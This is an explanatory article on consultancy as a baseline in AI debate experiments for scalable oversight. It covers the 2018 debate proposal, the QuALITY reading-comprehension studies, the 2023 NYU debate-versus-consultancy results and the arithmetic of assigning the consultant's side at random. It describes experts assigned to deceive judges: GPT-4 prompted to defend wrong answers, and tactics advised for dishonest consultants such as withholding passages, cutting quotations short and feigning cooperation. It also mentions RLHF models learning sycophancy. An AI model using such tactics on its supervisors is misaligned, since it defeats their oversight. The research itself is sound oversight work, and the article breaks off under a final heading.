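# Consultancy as a baseline in AI debate experiments

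## Debate experiments before 2023 and what they were compared with

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two equally capable experts argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge picks one. The experts and the judge may be people or language models. Researchers test the method by measuring how often the judge picks the correct answer, a result that is hard to interpret without a baseline. Since 2023 the usual baseline has been consultancy, in which one expert argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time. Earlier experiments compared debate with a judge who heard no arguments.

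### The proposal of 2018

Developers train language models partly on human feedback, by having people score or rank answers and favouring those that score well. When people cannot tell good answers from bad ones, this training rewards answers that only sound right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term "scalable oversight" for the ability to keep supervising models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, after they reach roughly human-level performance.

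Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested setting one AI system against another in a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact beforehand, but each comes out because one agent needed it to win. The exchange stays short because it follows a single line of dispute.

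Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the assumption that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, will find that strategy. They treat the assumption as an empirical question. One of their worries is that people may keep believing what they believed before the debate.

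The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computation they require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as the question grows. A judge that answers question q alone computes H(q) and can settle problems in the class P. If one agent can offer a supporting statement x for the judge to check, an answer is true when some x passes, written ∃x H(q, x), and the judge can settle problems in NP. If an opponent can reply to x with any y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so some x must pass whatever the reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, optimal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

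All this assumes ideal players. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original scheme relies on an honest side able to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they give protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. The NP case, in which a judge has one expert and no opponent, is the relevant one for the history of baselines. The theory included it in 2018, but the debate experiments of the next four years skipped it and compared a judge with two experts to a judge alone.

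In the first of these experiments, Irving and colleagues showed two agents a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, and hid it from the judge. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. One agent claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not falsify, until the judge had six. For comparison, the same judge looked at six pixels picked at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time, while the honest agent won 88.9% of the debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

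Part of that gain comes from a change of task. A judge shown random pixels had to choose among ten digits, while the debate judge only compared the two claimed digits, although the liar could pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. In another version, the liar made no claim in advance and won if the judge named any wrong digit, so the judge again had to choose among all ten. Accuracy in that version was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still 15 and 11.5 points higher than with random pixels. But the random-pixel baseline removed both agents at once, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the judge would have been with only one of them. Accuracy might have been even higher with an honest agent alone and far lower with a liar alone.

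### An expert who has read the story

Debate is meant for systems that reason better than their judges, but in 2018 existing systems were mostly weaker than people. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, such as the hidden digit, so that extra knowledge would substitute for better reasoning. This design, called information asymmetry, was later used in debates in ordinary language, once a suitable set of questions existed.

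*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three quarters of the questions concern fiction, mostly science fiction. The question writers read the whole text before writing questions, each with four possible answers. Five annotators then had 45 seconds to answer each question and could see the text for 40 of those seconds, enough to skim or to search for a keyword. The questions that most of these annotators got wrong, half of the total, form a subset called HARD. Other annotators read the text without a time limit, answered the questions, and marked which wrong option was the best distractor. To estimate human accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers, three per question, again with no time limit. The majority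 answer was right 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on HARD.

The distractor votes make it easy to turn such a question into a debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the correct answer and the distractor that untimed readers had chosen most often, and gave the story to the debaters but not the judge. The judge reads only the arguments and short quotations from the story. Because the interface highlights these quotations as verbatim, a debater can misdescribe the story but not misquote it, just as the agents in the digit game could not lie about a pixel's value. General knowledge is almost no help because the stories are invented. In 91% of those debates, the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%.

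Withholding a text from the judge is a rather crude way to make one party more expert than another. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the restriction artificial, since a superhuman system would probably also differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning. Quoting the text can give the judge missing facts, but it can't make up for a lack of skill.

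The main measurement in these studies is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. The studies compare it with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the no-expert baseline, the accuracy of a judge who answers without the source text or any expert, which should be near 50% on two-option questions about an unread story. The ceiling is the accuracy of a full-information judge, who also answers alone but has the text. Kenton and colleagues call these "QA without article" and "QA with article", while *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses "naive" and "expert". A debate helps judges if it raises their accuracy above the floor, and at the ceiling they do as well as if they had read the text. The ceiling is usually below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong. Michael and colleagues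 put it at about 92.5% for their own questions, based on the debaters' ratings of the official answers.

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, named a related design sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a way for the weaker group to reproduce the stronger group's judgements. Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version. Participants had five minutes for each four-option QuALITY question, too little to read the story, and could chat with a language model that had the text. Participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, while the model alone scored at most 66.9% and unhurried readers scored 93.5%. The participant averages come from four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth who scored 89% without help and so didn't need the assistant.

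### Two null results with human debaters

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates in which each side made only one argument. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and wrote arguments of at most 500 characters for the answers they were assigned, about half of which were wrong. Each argument came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They saw the two opposing arguments side by side and, unlike the judges in the 2023 design, could also look at the story for 90 seconds.

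In one of the two control conditions, judges had their 90 seconds with only the story. In the other, they also had the writers' excerpts, but not the arguments. No judge saw the same question under more than one condition. The table gives judge accuracy in per cent, with columns that group the questions by the reason Parrish and colleagues had chosen each question's wrong option. Either it had fooled readers in a hurry, or unhurried readers had named it the best distractor, or both. Both reasons applied to about half of the questions.

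| What the judge saw | Both reasons | Fooled hurried readers only | Best distractor for unhurried readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0 | 70.2 | 62.5 |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7 | 71.2 | 67.7 |

The middle row shows that the gain of one to five points between the top and bottom rows came from the excerpts. The arguments, if anything, lowered the judges' scores slightly. Judges in the middle row still had help from experts, because the excerpts were picked by two people who had read the story and took opposite sides. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the arguments from that of the evidence, but it doesn't show how judges would have done with excerpts from only one writer.

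Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was a deeper problem, because the two writers worked independently and neither argument addressed the other's flaws. Such an experiment barely tests the 2018 assumption, since a judge who never sees a refutation cannot benefit from one.

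Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added the missing replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired professional writers to answer each existing argument with a counter-argument and new excerpts. After a pilot with 32 judges, they kept the better-performing half and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges moved a seven-point slider towards one of the two answers, or left it in the middle to abstain, first after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the control condition, judges had only the story and the excerpts.

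After the second round, judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them. They were wrong 20.7% of the time with the arguments and 17.5% without, and abstained on the rest. Parrish and colleagues also ran the task with a payment scheme that made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 75% sure. Under that scheme, judges were right 64.7% of the time with the arguments and 66.7% without, and wrong 13.3% of the time with them and 13.7% without. An analysis of variance that excluded abstentions showed no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the payment scheme.

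With only sixteen judges, the experiment could have missed a real effect of a few points. Still, wherever accuracy differed, it was lower with the arguments. Poor writing is not an obvious explanation, since annotators who checked a sample of the arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average. A better explanation may be that five minutes with the story and a set of well-chosen excerpts had already closed much of the knowledge gap that debate is meant to bridge. Parrish and colleagues limited their conclusion to reading comprehension and thought that debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

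These experiments found no gain in accuracy. If judges had been much more accurate with debate than alone, the cause might have been the opponent's rebuttals or simply the presence of someone who had read the story. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues gained 28 points from a single unreliable assistant that nobody contradicted, although it had not been told to mislead them. A debate that beats an unaided judge by the same margin may therefore owe none of the gain to the second debater. Testing this requires a comparison that keeps the expert and removes the opponent, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 and called consultancy.

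## The 2023 study that defined consultancy

Michael and colleagues at New York University made the missing comparison, collecting 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took turns as judges and experts. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument. In some sessions the expert was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released that March. Human judges took part in all four conditions: human debate, human consultancy, GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy.

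The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY. Michael and colleagues kept only those that readers with no time limit had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that an expert could rarely settle a question with one quotation.

### One session from start to finish

In a consultancy, the judge first reads a question and two possible answers and writes down a probability for each. The consultant defends one of the answers, chosen at random with even odds. The consultant, who can read the full story that the question is about, writes an opening argument with quotations. The judge replies with questions or demands and revised probabilities, which the consultant can see, and then decides whether to stop or continue for another round. The judge's probabilities when they stop are the final judgement, and the judge then learns the correct answer.

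One published transcript concerns "Muck Man", a story in which doctors rebuild people's bodies for life on other planets. The judge had to identify the primary benefit of becoming such a "changeling". The correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, and the judge initially gave it a 55% probability. The consultant had drawn the wrong answer, superhuman powers, and by the fifth round had persuaded the judge to give it 75%.

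The judge kept asking for the text around a phrase that the consultant had cut short. The consultant eventually quoted the words on either side of the gap but left out the seven in between. Each quotation was marked with its position in the story, so the judge noticed the omission and demanded the missing words, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge stopped after nine rounds and assigned 90% probability to the correct answer. Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as atypical.

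As the transcript shows, judges in a consultancy can question the consultant. In feedback sessions during the experiment, participants advised judges to request passages by line number, even at random, from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. Judges could also propose a rival account of the plot, so that the consultant would have to find evidence against it and would possibly expose a lie. Participants advised dishonest consultants to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or to look cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. Michael and colleagues allowed judges to ask questions in debates as well. They point out that this questioning makes consultancy a stronger and more realistic baseline than a one-way argument would be.

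In a debate, each expert could write up to 750 characters a round, of which up to 250 could be quotation. A consultant could write up to 1,500, of which up to 500 could be quotation, so the maximum amount of argument and evidence a judge could read per round was the same in both formats. If the limits per expert had been equal, debate judges could have done better simply because they had twice as much to read.

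Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of results, but competed on leaderboards. A judge's score for a session was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is zero for a judge who is certain and right. It is −1 at 50% and about −6.6 for someone who gave the correct answer only 1%. Under this rule judges get the best average by reporting what they believe, since the penalty for misplaced confidence outweighs the gain from exaggeration.

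The second term stops judges from prolonging a session until they have seen most of the story, which would remove the expert's advantage. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 so that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round if it raised that confidence by even two percentage points. They did not apply this penalty to debaters, because an expert who expected to lose might have tried to lose quickly.

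### A worst case of training on human feedback

The study motivated the design by comparing it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human ratings. In RLHF, developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an output. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings, even if the raters were fooled.

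Consultancy pairs a person without expertise with an expert whom that person cannot trust. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, Michael (2024) called it "the stand in for RLHF". If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, ratings based on debates should be a better training signal than ratings of a single model's claims.

Michael and colleagues name two differences between consultancy and RLHF. First, a dishonest consultant deceives on purpose, because the experimenters have assigned the wrong answer, so they call consultancy a "worst-case variant". In RLHF, dishonesty arises as a side effect of training, as when a model learns to agree with whatever opinion its user seems to hold (sycophancy). Second, a consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half of the time, which keeps the judge's starting odds the same as in debate, while a trained model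 may be right far more often.

Raters in RLHF also differ from the judges in the experiment because they usually assess a finished output without cross-examining the model. And nobody in the experiment trained a consultant on the judges' decisions, so the accuracy figures measure the quality of the feedback, not what a model would learn from it. "Worst case" also describes only the expert's aim. An expert who tries to deceive but does it badly is not a worst case, which matters for the GPT-4 results.

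Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person who questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

### Accuracy, length and confidence

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when the experts were human. With GPT-4 as the expert, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, but that difference was too small to draw conclusions from.

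| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round (characters, limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Expert text per round (characters, limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| Information per round (bits) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
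| Judge's score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The ten-point gap between the human conditions has a p-value of 0.04, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the format made no difference. Judges were correct in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because one more correct judgement in the consultancies would have raised the p-value to about 0.07, above the customary threshold of 0.05.

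Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from debate on questions from the same dataset. Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for the different outcome: their debaters always had to expect another reply, and their judges could ask questions but couldn't look at the story. Parrish and colleagues also used a baseline that is harder to beat, since their judge had the story and excerpts from both sides, while the judge in consultancy hears a single expert who may be lying.

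Human debates were also shorter than consultancies. Michael and colleagues put them at 68% of the length, which matches the ratio of rounds. The difference in text is smaller, because two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters of expert text for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. Debates used much less evidence, revealing an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for consultancies.

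Consultants quoted more than debaters and convinced judges of the truth less often. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants need to quote more because the judge has no other reason to believe their claims. In a debate, a claim that the opponent fails to refute becomes more credible even without a supporting quotation.

The row for information per round shows how far each round moved judges towards the correct answer. Going from 50% confidence in that answer to certainty would count as one bit. An average round of human debate supplied 0.09 bits, nine times as much as an average round of human consultancy.

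The score subtracts a penalty for the rounds from these small gains. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer would score −1, so the average judge in a human consultancy, at −1.24, would have done better by not consulting anyone. These judges were right about three times out of four, but even a judge who was right 74% of the time and reported 74% confidence every time would average about −0.83 on the first term of the score. Four rounds would subtract up to another 0.2, bringing the total close to −1. The actual judges scored lower because they were sometimes confident and wrong, which lowers a logarithmic score heavily. In human debates, judges averaged −0.89, slightly better than the −1 for stopping at once.

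Calibration error measures the gap between judges' stated confidence and their actual accuracy. Michael and colleagues sorted judgements into ten-point confidence bands and averaged the gap across the bands. Final judgements were off by an average of 11 points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. When they included the probabilities from every round, judges in all four conditions were overconfident above 90%. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Even in human debates, final judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

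### Honest and dishonest consultants

The judges' average accuracy of 74% combines two very different results. Dishonest human consultants, those who had drawn the wrong answer, deceived their judges 40% of the time, so judges were about 60% accurate with them. If the draw split the sessions evenly, judges were about 88% accurate with honest consultants.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern was reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues think that GPT-4's clumsy lies gave judges a strong signal, while its honest arguments were less decisive and left them in doubt. Judges learned to ask GPT-4 about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story, and its replies often revealed the truth. GPT-4 was also a poor advocate in general. In its consultancies, 26% of the quoted material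 repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% in human consultancies.

The model's training probably explains part of this. Michael and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and that they may not have found the best prompt. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about any model rewarded in training for truthful answers and then asked to defend a false one. In a follow-up project at New York University, people who could not program judged questions about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team gave up chiefly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

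The GPT-4 figures show what one model could do in 2023 when prompted but not trained for the role. Experiments with newer models have produced different results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert on scientific and technological topics. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in consultancies accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their task involved no hidden text and their judges often held a prior opinion, so comparing these results with GPT-4's 78% and 80% doesn't measure progress. The results do show that the 2023 tie between debate and consultancy does not hold for all language models.

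### Where judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues ran one question about a spy story, "The Cool War", in all four conditions. Judges had to decide why a Russian agent, Pashkov, sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the alternative was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

The human consultant had been assigned the alternative answer and had a good quotation to support it, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned that the police later arrested the Cubans with a cache of arms, but said that even this would be a hard case to make. The judge had seen an earlier quotation in which Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, but never learned that he then left it in a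 stolen car for others to find. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and remarked that some evidence might be hidden. Under the scoring formula, the session scored below −1.8.

In the human debate on the same question, the opposing debater quoted the passage about the invoice and the car. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, assigning 99% probability to the correct answer. Michael and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often such outcomes occurred.

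They reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong judgement and marked the causes, allowing more than one per session. The table lists the most common causes as percentages of the wrong judgements in each format.

| Cause of the error | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest expert did not present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
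| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest expert played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

Missing evidence caused problems in both formats, but for different reasons. A dishonest consultant had every reason to withhold the decisive passage, so the judge had to uncover it through questioning. In a debate, the honest debater wanted to present that passage but sometimes overlooked it. Some judges also stopped debates after one round, which left the debaters no chance to refute each other.

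These percentages come from only 25 wrong judgements in consultancies and 24 in debates, so the 52% represents thirteen sessions and the 46% represents eleven. The research team members who assigned the causes had also debated and judged in the experiment, and they knew which format they were reading.

### Skill and the order of data collection

Michael and colleagues argue from the results of the four conditions that as experts become more skilled, debate becomes more accurate and consultancy less accurate. If that is right, debate's advantage should grow as AI systems become more capable, a property that a method for supervising them should have.

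The first piece of evidence is that judge accuracy was higher with skilled human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) but lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). But the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from those of either human condition, so neither difference is reliable by itself.

People were better consultants than GPT-4 in both the honest and dishonest roles. Judges were roughly 14 points more accurate with an honest human consultant than with an honest GPT-4, and 27 points less accurate with a dishonest human than with a dishonest GPT-4. Skill thus seems to help honest consultants too, but judges' average accuracy fell because it helped dishonest ones more. This balance could differ for other experts. GPT-4's weakness as a liar may also reflect its honesty training more than a lack of ability.

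The error analysis supports the inference only indirectly. Better debaters would presumably miss less evidence, which would remove many of the debate errors, and better consultants would hide evidence more successfully. But greater skill would also help the dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that some of the 84% may be due to dishonest debaters failing to find strategies that would have worked.

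Timing may also have affected the comparison between debate and consultancy. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 to its platform in July. Over those months some participants left and others joined, so the formats had different mixtures of judges and experts. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were already experienced with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancies and GPT-4. Some of the gap between the formats could therefore come from practice. Practice could also have favored consultancy, since people who judged consultancies in the summer may already have had months of general experience.

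Michael and colleagues checked whether particular stories or questions largely decided the outcome, because they had used several questions from each story and sometimes ran more than one session on a question. If so, results within a story or question should vary much less than results overall. They found little sign of this. In human consultancies, for example, the variance was 0.20 overall and 0.19 within stories.

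The study also used a statistical model that gave each judge a skill level, which could differ between conditions. In this model, moving from human debate to human consultancy roughly halves the odds of a correct judgement. A typical judge's accuracy falls from about 86% to 75%, close to the raw difference. The p-value was 0.0487, just under the 0.05 threshold. Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from human debate.

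The model accounts for the possibility that better judges happened to handle more of the debates, but not for who the consultants were or how much practice a judge had with each format. It therefore gives some support to the finding that people judged human debates more accurately than human consultancies. The trend with skill, however, still depends on treating GPT-4 and a university debate team as two points on one scale of skill. A better test would vary the skill of one kind of expert and keep the rest of the design the same, as later experiments with language models tried to do.

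## Why the consultant's side is assigned at random

These accuracy figures depend on how often the consultant argued for the correct answer, which the researchers set. An ordinary adviser recommends the answer it believes, so the recommendation itself is evidence. If a doctor who is right nine times out of ten recommends an operation, the patient has reason to agree before hearing any argument. A consultant defends an answer assigned at random, so a judge who gives each answer a 50% chance of being correct should still do so after learning which one the consultant is defending.

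In a debate both answers have an advocate, so the judge can't infer anything from an answer having one. The agents in the 2018 proposal chose their own answers, but Michael and colleagues assigned answers in debates too, so that one debater always defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. A judge who learns nothing from such a debate will be right half the time, and assigning the consultant's side at random gives the same odds to a judge who learns nothing from the consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study in which people judged claims about COVID-19, also gave the consultant a 50% chance of being correct to make the comparison with debate fair.

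### Accuracy at even and uneven odds

Let p be the probability that the consultant argues for the correct answer. The acceptance rate a is how often the judge sides with a consultant whose answer is correct, and b is how often the judge sides with one whose answer is wrong. With only two answers on offer, a judge who rejects the wrong one picks the correct one. The judge can therefore be right in two ways, by accepting a correct answer or by rejecting a wrong one:

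accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

When p is 1/2, this becomes

accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

These formulas, and the examples worked from them below, are arithmetic and not findings from a paper.

When the consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, a judge's expected accuracy depends only on how much more often the judge believes honest consultants than dishonest ones. A judge who believes both equally often scores 50% on average, whether that means believing every consultant, none of them, or 80% of them.

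For the GPT-4 consultancies of 2023, where a = 0.74 and b = 0.13, the formula gives 80.5%, close to the 80% that Michael and colleagues reported.

The table shows how a judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 would do as the consultant becomes more reliable, compared with a judge who always agrees with the consultant. These values are close to how people judged human consultants in that study.

| How often the consultant is right | Accuracy with a = 0.9, b = 0.4 | Accuracy of always agreeing |
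|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 70% | 81% | 70% |
| 80% | 84% | 80% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |

The judge's accuracy rises from 75% to 87% because the consultant is right more often, not because the judge has become any better at judging. In the bottom row of the table, where the consultant is right 90% of the time, the judge lowers accuracy. Over 100 sessions, the judge catches six of the ten wrong answers but rejects nine of the ninety correct ones, whereas accepting every answer would give 90% accuracy. Once the consultant is right more than six times out of seven, or about 86% of the time, this judge would do better to agree with everything. A researcher who saw only the 87% might take it for the best result in the column.

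Even odds remove the reward for deferring to the consultant, but a judge who ignores the consultant and answers from memory will still side with honest consultants more often than with dishonest ones, if that memory is right more than half the time. The gap between these two rates, a and b, may therefore not come from the consultant's arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right about 61.4% of the claims before the consultancy began. Researchers still need a no-expert baseline, or a judgement from before the session, to measure what the consultant added.

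When a judge has prior opinions, deferring to a consultant who argues for the correct answer half the time pulls the judge's accuracy towards 50%, whether it started above or below that. Carro and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and gave it either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each topic. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the mistaken one. Both changes could come from the judge sometimes dropping its own view and siding with the consultant, whichever answer the consultant had, so the rise doesn't necessarily show that its judgement improved.

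### Michael's defence of the even split

Michael, the first author of the 2023 study, explained the choice in a 2024 online exchange, replying to a proposal to let consultants choose their own answers. He gave the example of comparing debate with a model trained on human feedback that is known to be 90% accurate. Anyone could defer to that model and be right 90% of the time without supervising it. The judge of a debate between two assigned answers can't do this, because the assignment doesn't indicate which answer is more likely to be correct. The comparison would therefore credit the method of supervision with accuracy the model already had.

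Michael objected to correcting for different starting points because the final accuracies would no longer be directly comparable, and human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated. He thought a fairer comparison for a 90% accurate model would be a model trained through debate that also gave probabilities for its answers. Nobody in his group had yet got such training to work, so he saw no clear way to assign those probabilities. Debate had to start from 50%, so consultancy had to as well.

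He also argued that even odds make a difference between methods easier to detect. He wanted to measure how much useful information a judge gets from a given kind of help. If deferring to the consultant already gives 90% accuracy, any method worth using must score between 90% and 100%. A choice between two equally likely answers leaves 1 bit to learn, while a choice in which one answer is 90% likely leaves only 0.47 bits.

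An experiment needs more sessions to tell two methods apart when judges can already do well by deferring to the consultant. Suppose one method leaves judges no better off than deferring, while another eliminates half of the remaining errors. If deferring is right 50% of the time, the two accuracies are 50% and 75%, and a standard sample-size calculation gives about 55 sessions per method for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If deferring is right 90% of the time, the accuracies are 90% and 95%, and the same chance requires about 430 sessions per method. Both human conditions in the 2023 study had fewer than half that many sessions.

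Michael said he personally would not want to use 50/50 consultancy, in which the consultant's side is chosen at random, to answer questions in practice, and that the baseline was never intended for that. But he thought practical use might move back towards even odds of the model being right or wrong. Once a model became fairly trustworthy, supervisors would have to avoid agreeing with it out of habit, and one way to do that would be to focus on cases where it was likely to be wrong.

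His argument is convincing as long as the aim is to measure how well judges separate true cases from false ones. It is a weaker guide to which method to use with a model that is usually right, because the ranking of two methods can change with how often the model is right. At even odds, the judge from the table, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, is correct 75% of the time, while a more trusting judge, with a = 0.99 and b = 0.6, is correct 69.5% of the time. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, the trusting judge is more accurate, at 93.1% against 87%, because rejecting a correct answer is now the more common mistake. The order switches when the consultant is right about 69% of the time.

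Michael also conceded that, even if debate works much better from a 50% start, he could imagine consultancy catching up over the course of training, or the two methods failing on different questions. Experiments with even odds and answer pairs chosen in advance would not reveal either possibility.

### A draw for each session, or every question twice

In their 2023 study, Michael and colleagues drew the consultant's side separately for each session, so judges could not predict it by counting earlier honest and dishonest consultants. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes the same procedure for its human judges and explains why it did not guarantee each judge an equal number of honest and dishonest consultants. Under such a quota, a judge who had agreed with the first several consultants would have reason to distrust the rest. The quota would have been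 a bigger problem in the 2023 study, where judges learned the correct answer after every session and could have kept an exact count. With ten consultancies, five of each kind, a judge who had met all five honest consultants by the eighth session would know that the last two were lying.

A drawback of random assignment is that some judges meet far more dishonest consultants than others. In the main human test of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, each of the 21 judges handled roughly two dozen consultancies. If the side is drawn independently each time, 24 consultancies will split 15 to 9 or more unevenly about three times out of ten. A judge who accepts 90% of honest consultants' answers and 40% of dishonest consultants' answers would score about 79% with fifteen honest consultants and nine dishonest ones, and about 71% with the numbers reversed.

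To correct for this, the researchers calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two. This gives (a + 1 − b)/2, the same formula as for even odds. The correction was worth making because the judges' accuracy varied widely with dishonest consultants, while the spread with honest consultants was about as small as in debate.

An uneven draw matters less over a whole experiment, but it can still affect the result. In 96 sessions, the number of honest consultants will typically differ from an even split of 48 by about five. With acceptance rates like those in the 2023 human consultancies, five extra honest consultants would add one or two correct judgements, or about 1.5 percentage points. Even one more correct judgement would have made that study's main result statistically insignificant.

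When the judge is a language model, researchers can avoid a chance imbalance by running every question twice, with the consultant defending the correct answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* did this with its model judges, and Carro and colleagues had their consultant argue for each of the two statements in separate runs. The split is then exactly even, and each question counts equally towards a and b. With random draws, honest consultants might by chance get the questions that are easier to argue. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores exactly 50% when both sides are run, but could score 62.5% if a random draw produced 15 honest consultants and 9 dishonest ones. Running both sides requires twice as many sessions per question.

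The same model can judge two consultancy runs on a question, one arguing for each answer, because it can begin each run with no memory of the other. A person who judged both runs would hear a case for each answer, but consultancy is meant to show how well judges do when they hear only one side. Studies with human judges therefore have to give the two sides of a question to different people, who may differ in skill.

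When an experiment runs both sides, the judge gives a separate verdict in each run, so a judge who believes both consultants is right once and wrong once. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also tests ensembled consultancy, which averages the judge's scores from the two runs. Suppose a judge gives the honest consultant's answer 95% in one run and the dishonest consultant's answer 70% in the other, leaving 30% for the correct answer. The second verdict is an error when the runs are scored separately, but averaging them gives the correct answer 62.5%, so the judge is counted as right on the question.

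### What the judge has to know about the odds

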